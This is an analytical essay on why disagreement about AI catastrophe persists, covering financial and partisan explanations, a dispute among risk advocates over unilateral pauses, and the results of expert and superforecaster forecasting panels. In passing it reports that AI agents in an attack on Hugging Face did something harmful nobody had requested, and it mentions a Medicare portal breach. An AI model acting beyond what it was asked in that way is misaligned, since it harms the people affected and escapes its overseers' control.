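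Suppose a researcher who fears an AI catastrophe leaves an AI company, sells her shares and moves to a university where hardly anyone shares her fear. If the fear served her interests as a shareholder, it should fade once she has sold. If she absorbed it from her colleagues, it should fade as she absorbs the views of her new ones. If it was an ordinary forecast, it should change when, and only when, she learns something relevant. The frame account predicts that she will keep the fear and interpret new events through it, even when people around her draw the opposite conclusion from those events.

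### Money

Each side tends to attribute the other's views to self-interest. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a public warning about AI, critics on X accused risk advocates of running a paid campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) turned the accusation on the critics. He collected over 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked after the resignation. The accounts promoting them included the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups with industry backing.

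The spike in posts is weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's thread got 173 million views, so sincere critics would also have posted more that month. Because Johnston found the accounts by searching for the attacks, his sample cannot show what share of all sceptics have industry ties. He grants that some of the heaviest posters have no known ties, and that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI.

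Other critics think the warnings are marketing. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) interviews the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. But Alexander has quite specific evidence that the companies' leaders held these fears before they had companies. In 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he discussed at length with Yudkowsky how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak. Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and Coxon probably gave up millions too.

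Their fear outlasted their financial stake, which self-interest alone would not predict. But these people left because they were afraid, so their cases cannot establish whether fear would also last in someone who left for another reason. People who were sincere at first may also become self-interested later. A founder may honestly fear AI and still prefer the safety rules that suit his company.

Political spending is a better test, because companies with similar interests should want similar rules. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors. A rival network, Public First, started months later to counter it and supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went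 to elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries for the 2026 midterm elections, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one New York candidate, Alex Bores. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors donated over $180 million in total to political groups.

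Anthropic and OpenAI sell much the same product, yet money connected with them went to opposite sides. The split goes back to when their leaders worked together at OpenAI. In 2017, Amodei hired Page Hedley to advise the company on policy. Hedley later told the *New Yorker*, in an account Alexander quotes, that he proposed a coalition of AI companies to avert an arms race, and that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Hedley's memory may favour his own side, but the two men had a stake in the same company and saw its main problem differently.

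Someone who favours the interest account can reply that Anthropic profits from a reputation for caution. That may be true, but if commercial interest can explain both support for regulation and opposition to it, it predicts neither. Interests better explain how often the public hears each view, but money has not bought much agreement. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By Sledge's count, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, apparently because the public had turned against the industry over data centres and jobs.

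All of this is compatible with the frame account, since Rein and Schön treat interests as one ingredient of a frame. On this account, people's frames also affect what they think their interests are. For example, an executive who expects AI to kill his children will see less reason to build it quickly than one who expects it to cure them.

### Group loyalty

Research on cultural cognition suggests that people judge risks partly by what their group believes. The law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues showed Americans a table of results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 got better, and of the 128 who did not, 107 got better. The recovery rate was lower with the cream (75%) than without it (84%), but the cream can seem to work because more patients got better with it. People who were good with numbers usually noticed that the rate was lower.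 When the same kind of table described a ban on carrying concealed handguns, they were much more likely to find the right answer if it suited their politics. Kahan concluded that skill with numbers can deepen a political divide, though later replications have not always found this.

If opinions about AI worked in the same way, people's politics would predict them well, and learning more about AI would make the groups disagree more. American polls do show a party gap. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In a survey of 2,140 adults the same month, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

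The 22-point gap is substantial, but majorities in both parties gave the same answer. Republicans did so in the month that Donald Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Similar shares of both parties also wanted the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries, where the parties already disagreed. Neither party has a clear position on AI for its supporters to follow, and 39% of adults trusted neither to handle AI well.

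Two studies also find little sign of a simple political divide. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between sets of AI rules. Respondents' left-right political position did not strongly predict whether they preferred safety or innovation, national or international rules, or government regulation or self-regulation by companies. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that many people in Europe endorsed both hopeful and fearful statements about AI, so they do not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists.

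These results apply to the public. Group loyalty could matter much more among people who write about AI risk for a living, many of whom know one another. Risk advocates often come from effective altruism and the online rationalist community, where people who doubt the danger may lose friends. Party polls cannot test this. A better test would show people in these circles the same argument under different authors' names and check whether their judgment of it changes.

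Partisans are also working to make AI a matter of identity. According to Johnston, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". If such messages succeed, identity could explain the disagreement much better in a few years than it does now.

### Ordinary disagreement

The simplest alternative to frame conflict, and the hardest to dismiss, is that AI's future is uncertain and sensible people start with different estimates. On this account, their estimates should converge as they learn more. This fits well with the previous section's finding that opponents differ mainly over causes and forecasts. It also fits the fact that some people changed their minds about AI in 2026.

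Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the dispute in roughly this way in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He distinguishes two schools of thought. One expects AI to bring a revolution as big as the industrial one without yet replacing everything people do. People who believe this, he writes, will naturally want everyone to share such an important technology. The other school thinks AI that could destroy the world may be less than three years away, in which case people who keep building it at full speed look like a "death cult". On this account, each side's attitude is a natural response to its forecast and doesn't require a different frame.

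An objection is that the camps seem to have moved further apart in 2026, just as evidence was pouring in. But ordinary disagreement can widen before it narrows. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance to the view that AI will become uncontrollable and another gives it 1%. Incidents then occur that both consider five times as likely if that view is true. (The figures assume that the incidents are independent.)

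| Incidents so far | First person's estimate | Second person's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| **1** | 56% | 5% | 51 points |
| **2** | 86% | 20% | 66 points |
| **3** | 97% | 56% | 41 points |
| **4** | 99% | 86% | 13 points |

After two incidents, these people are much further apart than when they began, even though they agree completely about what each incident means. An observer who stopped watching then might wrongly diagnose a frame conflict. Observers can tell the difference by the direction in which people's views move. In an ordinary disagreement, the same event moves everyone's views the same way, though by different amounts, whereas in a frame conflict it may move them in opposite directions, or one side may deny that it matters.

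Judging by the evidence from 2026, the ordinary account fits the dispute over AI's capabilities better than the dispute over what its failures mean. Almost everyone moved in the same direction on capability, including Narayanan, who became more explicit about what would prove his framework wrong. Responses on danger differed more. Risk advocates saw the breach of the Medicare portal as a loss of control, while Korman took it as a reason to stop talking about machine gods.

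Time may also fail to settle the matter before governments have to decide. People can settle ordinary disagreements by waiting for the result, as doctors wait for a biopsy, but here one possible result is human extinction. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, writes that there is no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. If AI did kill everyone in that time, he would be wrong, but nobody would be left to learn from it. Three safe years would settle little, as with *AI 2027*.

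### More than two sides

In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies and rejects the idea of two opposing camps. The guide's opening picture puts Gebru and Hinton beside Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. These people do not belong to one camp, and sorting them into two would not help much.

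The oldest cross-cutting dispute is between "AI safety" and "AI ethics". ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* notes that "AI safety" used to mean solving practical problems, such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. Risk advocates now use the term mostly to mean preventing catastrophe. People who work on AI ethics study harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions about loans and jobs, and often see talk of extinction as a distraction from those harms. Risk advocates reply that injustices on a ship matter less if it is about to hit an iceberg.

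*The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that the debate has three sides, and that on almost every question two of them side against the third. People who worry about present harms agree with risk advocates that AI is dangerous, and with AI optimists that extinction should not be a priority. Risk advocates and optimists agree that AI is advancing very fast. Counting only two sides can hide conflicts between allies' arguments. In a public debate that year, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke on the same team against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. LeCun argued that engineers would solve AI's problems, while Mitchell doubted that AI could threaten humanity's existence any time soon and worried more about jobs and disinformation.

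One reader of the post objected that three sides were still too few, because the heads of the leading companies warn about catastrophe and build the technology anyway. The next table adds this group and several others.

| Group | Main question | Where it agrees with risk advocates | Where it agrees with AI optimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critics of present harms** | Whom is AI hurting now, and who profits? | Companies need outside control | Extinction should not be the priority |
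| **National-security hawks** | Which country will lead? | AI is powerful enough to be dangerous | Slowing down alone is a mistake |
| **Populists** | Who gave technology companies the right to decide? | Companies should not build superintelligence without public consent | A small elite should not control AI |
| **Labour groups** | Who gains and loses at work? | Companies should not set the terms alone | AI's effects depend on how employers use it |
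| **Worried builders** | Can a careful company get there first? | Catastrophe is a serious possibility | The benefits are vast, and giving up the lead is unwise |

The hawks are the strongest challenge to the two-sided picture, because many people accept the risk advocates' premise and the optimists' conclusion. A person can fear both losing control of AI and a rival country controlling it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Americans were still split over whether it is acceptable to slow down if the country might fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead over China.

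Populists and labour groups mostly ask who has power. In October 2025, Bannon and Hinton both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. For labour groups, the dispute can be quite tractable. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. They didn't have to agree with the studios about superintelligence to win a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI.

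*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* adds that some people in the debate care mainly about business revenue. That is a motive rather than a frame, and people in any faction can have it.

Schön and Rein's theory allows for a dispute among six frames, since they never limited controversies to two. The map is therefore evidence against a simple split between risk advocates and AI optimists, but not against the theory. However, if a theorist can add a frame every time a new group disagrees, the theory won't explain any debate because it will fit all of them.

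### Should a worried company stop alone?

If frames determine what people think should be done, two people who share a frame should mostly agree about the remedy. Alexander and Mowshowitz move in the same circles, support advocacy for a global pause and fear that AI will kill everyone. But in November 2026 they fell out publicly over whether a company that shares their fear should stop when its rivals will not.

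Alexander, quoted by Mowshowitz, defines SURA (stopping unilaterally and raising awareness) to mean that companies worried about alignment must stop even if others race on, that their employees should quit whatever their role, and that worried countries should restrict AI even if other countries do not. He sorts strategies into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, a fallback in which the most careful companies build a lead and use it to make their AI safe before less careful rivals catch up. He thinks Plan A is better but will probably fail, so he does not want to wreck Plan C by having all the careful people leave the careful companies.

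Mowshowitz accepts much of this, including that many of the scenarios in which humanity survives involve Plan C. But he thinks reasonable forms of unilateral stopping may help both plans.

A small disagreement can separate them. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a global pause. If only the worried companies stop, a global pause becomes more likely, but the chance of surviving without one may fall.

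| | Chance of a global pause | Chance of surviving without a pause | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worried companies keep going** | 20% | 50% | 58% |
| **They stop, with little damage to Plan C** | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| **They stop, with serious damage to Plan C** | 30% | 40% | 55% |

Stopping is worthwhile here if it lowers the chance of surviving without a pause by less than about six percentage points. Two people who disagree only about the size of that drop could give a company opposite advice. Someone who thinks Plan C has only a 10% chance of working should favour stopping even if stopping reduces that chance to zero, because the overall chance of survival would still rise from 26% to 27%. So part of the dispute depends on how hard alignment is and part on what happens after people resign, and people can disagree about both without having different frames.

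Some of the disagreement was also about definitions. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving objects that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that a company stop capability research, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. Much of the damage to Plan C would then be temporary. Alexander's criticism applies much better to a company that shuts down for good.

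Other objections are moral, so no estimate would resolve them. Mowshowitz says he does not base his ethics on absolute rules, but building something that might kill everyone still seems wrong to him. Buterin argues that Plan C amounts to the accelerationists' plan, because in both, the good side races to get there before the bad side. He thinks this betrays a principle he learned from Alexander's essays, that people should use only methods they would be happy for everyone to use. Alexander answered that his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Pace (2026) quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* but remains deeply uncomfortable with Alexander's position.

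This quarrel is bad evidence for group loyalty as the main explanation, since friends and admirers are on opposite sides of it. It also limits what a shared frame can explain. The risk frame told all of these people what the problem was, but not what a company should do about it tomorrow morning. Decker, who thinks AI is nowhere near killing everyone, agrees with Alexander about SURA because leading companies need a lead to be able to afford caution. (An AI company called Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.)

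Opinions about the remedy can also change while the frame stays the same. In *ai 132 part 2 actively making it worse*, written before 2026, Mowshowitz reported that few people who feared extinction from AI then favoured a pause, and that even fewer wanted one company or the West to stop alone. By November 2026, Alexander believed that their community had reached a consensus in favour of SURA. He may have exaggerated, but the community's opinion about the remedy had changed a good deal without a similar change in its belief that AI might kill everyone.

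The dispute also poses a problem for Schön and Rein. They expect evidence to settle disputes between people who share a frame, yet a month of argument among such people had not settled this one. One could reply that Alexander and Buterin must hold different frames, one about winning a race and the other about fair rules. That may be right, but inferring different frames after the fact is exactly what makes critics suspicious of the theory.

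### Is the explanation circular?

Researchers usually infer a person's frame from what that person says in a dispute, then use the frame to explain why the dispute continues. This is circular, like explaining a man's quarrels by his quarrelsomeness when the quarrels are the only evidence of it. The earlier comparison of three frames drew on essays and speeches written for the AI debate, so it describes the positions well but cannot show that frames caused them.

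*Understanding support for AI regulation* comes closer to an independent test. It split respondents into those who saw AI mainly as a risk and those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, then mapped which beliefs predicted which others. Worries about different topics were more tightly connected among the risk-minded. This suggests that the two groups differ in how they organise their beliefs, as the frame account predicts, and not only in how much they fear. But the test is not fully independent, because the researchers still sorted people by their view of AI. Similarly, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people who see AI as risky prefer rules that put safety first, but we would expect that even without a theory of frames.

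To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to measure people's frames in advance, on topics other than AI. They could ask people about nuclear power, new medicines and genetically modified crops, and record which comparisons they make and who they think bears the burden of proof. After a new event in AI, such as a serious accident, they could use those frames to predict how each person would interpret it. For comparison, they could also make predictions from each person's employer, social circle and earlier probability estimates. If adding the frame did not make those predictions more accurate, it would not help explain the disagreement.

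Several other findings would count against the account. If people's estimates of the danger converged and they then agreed about policy, the dispute would have been an ordinary disagreement about those estimates. If researchers at AI companies changed their minds soon after selling their shares, financial interests would look much more important. And if opponents could agree in advance on which results would matter, and then changed their views in the same direction once they saw the results, incompatible frames would explain little of the dispute.

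## Does forecasting the same questions bring the sides together?

People can argue for years about whether AI will soon be dangerous without events proving any of them wrong, because "soon" and "dangerous" are vague. A forecasting question sets a date and a threshold, such as whether an event caused by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Each person gives a probability, which can later be compared with what happened.

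Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it 90% scores 0.01, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. Nobody can grade a vague claim this way, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) argues that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts".

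Forecasting the same questions could bring opponents together before anyone knows the answers, if they persuade each other while comparing reasons, or afterward, if the answers lead them to revise their views. In an ordinary disagreement, both should happen at least some of the time, but in a frame conflict, opponents may accept the answers and still draw opposite lessons from them.

### The 2022 tournament

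From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuading others. Outcomes as far off as 2100 couldn't be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers scored the distant questions by how well participants predicted one another's forecasts.

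The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts gave a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, which excludes a future where people survive but permanently lose control. Many risk advocates fear that future just as much.

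Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts over months of argument. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where no result would prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This group also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

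That explanation is plausible, but the format may also have made persuasion harder. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants say they exchanged written messages with about a dozen mostly anonymous users, and one recalls waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Another participant complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass human level. A failure to persuade under these conditions is only modest evidence of a frame conflict.

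A follow-up survey suggests that much of the gap was about timing. The organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. They defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour.

| Question | Median superforecaster | Median expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction caused by AI by 2100** | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| **Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070** | 1% | 6% | 6 |
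| **Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070** | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

(The first row differs from the main results because only some participants answered the follow-up.) Once both groups assume that AGI arrives and allow another century for things to go wrong, experts are only about twice as worried as superforecasters. The comparison is rough, since fewer than 25 experts answered and the last two questions were not limited to outcomes caused by AI. Still, the result fits Koçak and colleagues' finding that forecasts are one of the main sources of disagreement.

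Although the two groups' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of eight, both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, perhaps because they thought work on AI had less money.

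### The first answers

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises a September 2025 report on those questions. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
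|---|---|---|
| **Score on MATH, a set of competition problems** | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| **Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects** | 7.2% | 25% |
| **Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts** | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should therefore, on this result alone, favour the experts' view of AI progress by nearly four to one.

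Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups had been too hopeful about climate technology, experts more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. Experts in both fields seem to have expected rapid progress in their own, which turned out to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

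The institute had hoped to learn whether the more accurate forecasters were also more worried. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so neither risk advocates nor sceptics could tell the other side to defer to the forecasters with the best record. But most of the 38 questions were poor tests of judgement about AI risk, since somebody who can forecast something like the price of hydrogen may have no idea whether training gives a machine the wrong goals.

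The next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

### A panel that keeps forecasting

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is due to run for three years and asks its members new questions about once a month. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

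On some questions, the superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group. The table combines results from two Forecasting Research Institute surveys, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (April and May 2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (May and June 2026).

| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100** | 2050 | 2047 |
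| **Year when AI reliably does software tasks that take an expert eight hours** | 2030 | 2028 |
| **Chance that an AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050** | 62% | 70% |

AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. "Reliably" means 80% of the time.

The change since 2022 partly reflects a different group of experts. In the tournament, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. The institute recruited more broadly for the panel. Following the same people over time is a better test of persuasion, and the institute did this by repeating a question about how important AI will be by 2040. Participants used a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months,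 the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

Both groups moved in the same direction, and the gap between them roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, as we would expect in an ordinary disagreement. But most individuals changed their answers very little, and 11% of participants lowered theirs by more than a point.

AI has continued to advance faster than the panel forecast. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the score represents five correct solutions. In May 2026 the evaluator METR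 found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of just over three hours with 80% success. The panel had expected three to four hours by the end of the year.

The panel's forecasts of a much larger disaster depend heavily on the speed of progress. The institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists both attributed the difference to society having less time to adapt when progress is faster. But they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a catastrophe on this scale. Both sides could learn something about this causal question by watching what governments do after each incident.

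### A mistake about scenarios

In the panel's first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute initially reported this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance that rapid progress would occur.

Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who was sure that progress would be slow might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report in November 2025 to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

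Critics also thought the slow scenario required too much progress. In it, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. One of the institute's researchers replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. People who read the same description so differently may give the same answer and mean different things by it. Part of the description is also out of date. In the slow scenario AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, but in mathematics it now does so regularly.

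### Scoring the Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave almost the same figure for 2030. Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis about 15 months after the survey began.

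The panel was not necessarily far too cautious, because the question sets strict conditions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, has to accept the solution. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible to produce without the AI.

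The superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule. He gave 40% for 2030, partly because the head of Google DeepMind said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. He also noticed that the Clay institute took about seven years to award its only previous prize, for the Poincaré conjecture.

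If a journal publishes the Riemann proof in 2027, the institute could accept it in 2029 at the earliest. The next table shows how the forecasts would score if the proof meets the 2030 deadline and if it does not.

| Forecast for 2030 | Brier score if accepted in time | Brier score if accepted later |
|---|---|---|
| **Median expert: 20%** | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| **Mayland: 40%** | 0.36 | 0.16 |

So the more cautious forecast could still get the better score, even though AI has helped to prove the hypothesis. Which forecast scores better now depends on how quickly mathematicians can read and understand the proof, and they do not seem to be rushing. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, expects that reaching a rigorous human understanding will be arduous and defends the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation. The title of Euronews' *AI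 just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) suggests that news editors accepted the proof sooner.

Under a slightly different question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the Riemann proof would probably not count, because the AI system has to work independently and Alpöge supplied the initial strategy. In June 2026, a group of only 17 forecasters expected an AI system to solve a Millennium Problem independently in December 2035.

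The forecasters' written reasons are easier to judge than their numbers. People who gave low probabilities because of the two-year rule may yet be right. But others wrote that language models could not do creative mathematics of this kind, or that AI would need entirely new architectures. One expert cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about these problems. Those reasons have proved wrong, however the forecasts are eventually scored. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he discovered the proof "working with Claude", which is a language model. A forecasting exercise that records reasons can therefore teach people something years before a question officially closes.

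### Changing dates and changing fears

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecast dates for advanced AI sharply forward in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

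Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it advanced in mathematics. He and the AI Futures Project started from different dates, and evidence moved both towards earlier ones.

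The researcher Ege Erdil did not join them. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a 27 November debate on Patel's podcast, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil can accept every test score and still dissent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares him with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. A crucial difference between their forecasts is how much they think benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, reveal about progress towards human-level AI. If two people disagree about this, a run of record scores will persuade one of them while the other waits for different evidence, such as a change in the economy. They could still narrow their disagreement by agreeing on what that evidence would be.

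These revisions were about when powerful AI will arrive, which has some bearing on how dangerous it will be. The panel's conditional forecasts suggest roughly how much. The experts' median forecast was a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If someone accepts these figures, ignores the moderate scenario for simplicity, and raises their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 80%, their overall risk estimate rises from 3.6% to 8.4%. This large increase comes entirely from the belief that faster progress makes AI more dangerous, so someone who assigns the same risk at either speed should not change their estimate.

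The public arguments fit this pattern. A week after the Riemann proof, Pinker was still arguing on Shermer's podcast that predictions of doomsday do not add up. He mostly doubts that a machine would want power and that people would let it take over, and a proof about prime numbers doesn't bear on either question. Earlier forecast dates can even strengthen an accelerationist's case for speed, because the cures are closer. Amodei did change his mind about slowing down, but he cited the attack on Hugging Face as well as the pace of progress. In that attack, AI agents did something harmful that nobody had asked for, which is more direct evidence about danger than any test of ability.

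### Do probabilities of extinction mean anything?

Pinker's complaint that such estimates are "moods with decimal points" applies to the tournament as much as to Alexander. An insurer who gives a house a 1% chance of burning down this year can check the figure against thousands of similar houses. No comparable cases exist for superintelligence, so nobody can check whether 3% or 0.38% was nearer the truth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

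These estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds, with examples of unlikely events such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

An employee of the institute, commenting personally on its announcement, replied that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament because most of the experts had already thought about extinction and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic answered that an effect this large could shrink a lot and still matter. Both points are reasonable, and giving experts and superforecasters the same two versions of the question could settle the disagreement.

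Scoring people on how well they predict one another's forecasts does not solve the problem, because predicting what people think is a different skill from predicting what will happen. In 2022, participants who were better at this tended to give lower estimates of extinction. That does not show the lower estimates were more reliable, since the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

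Forecasters have a better reply, that people cannot avoid these judgements by refusing to state them. A government that allows a company to train a powerful system is acting as if the risk were low enough to accept. If officials write down a probability, others can ask which steps it depends on and check whether it is consistent with the officials' other beliefs, without waiting to see what happens. One participant in the tournament recalled people who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

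A single probability of doom is therefore a poor summary, but several linked estimates can be useful. Forecasters can give one figure for slow progress and another for rapid progress, and add estimates for smaller harms with nearer dates. For example, the experts on the panel give a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. Pinker could bet on that, but since he already accepts that AI can cause accidents, losing would not commit him to any view about extinction.

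### What forecasting leaves in dispute

Forecasting is least useful when the two sides are worried about different problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's next survey, which asked about AI's benefits in June and July 2026. The median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The median expert also expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill about 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid, instead of 1.65 million.

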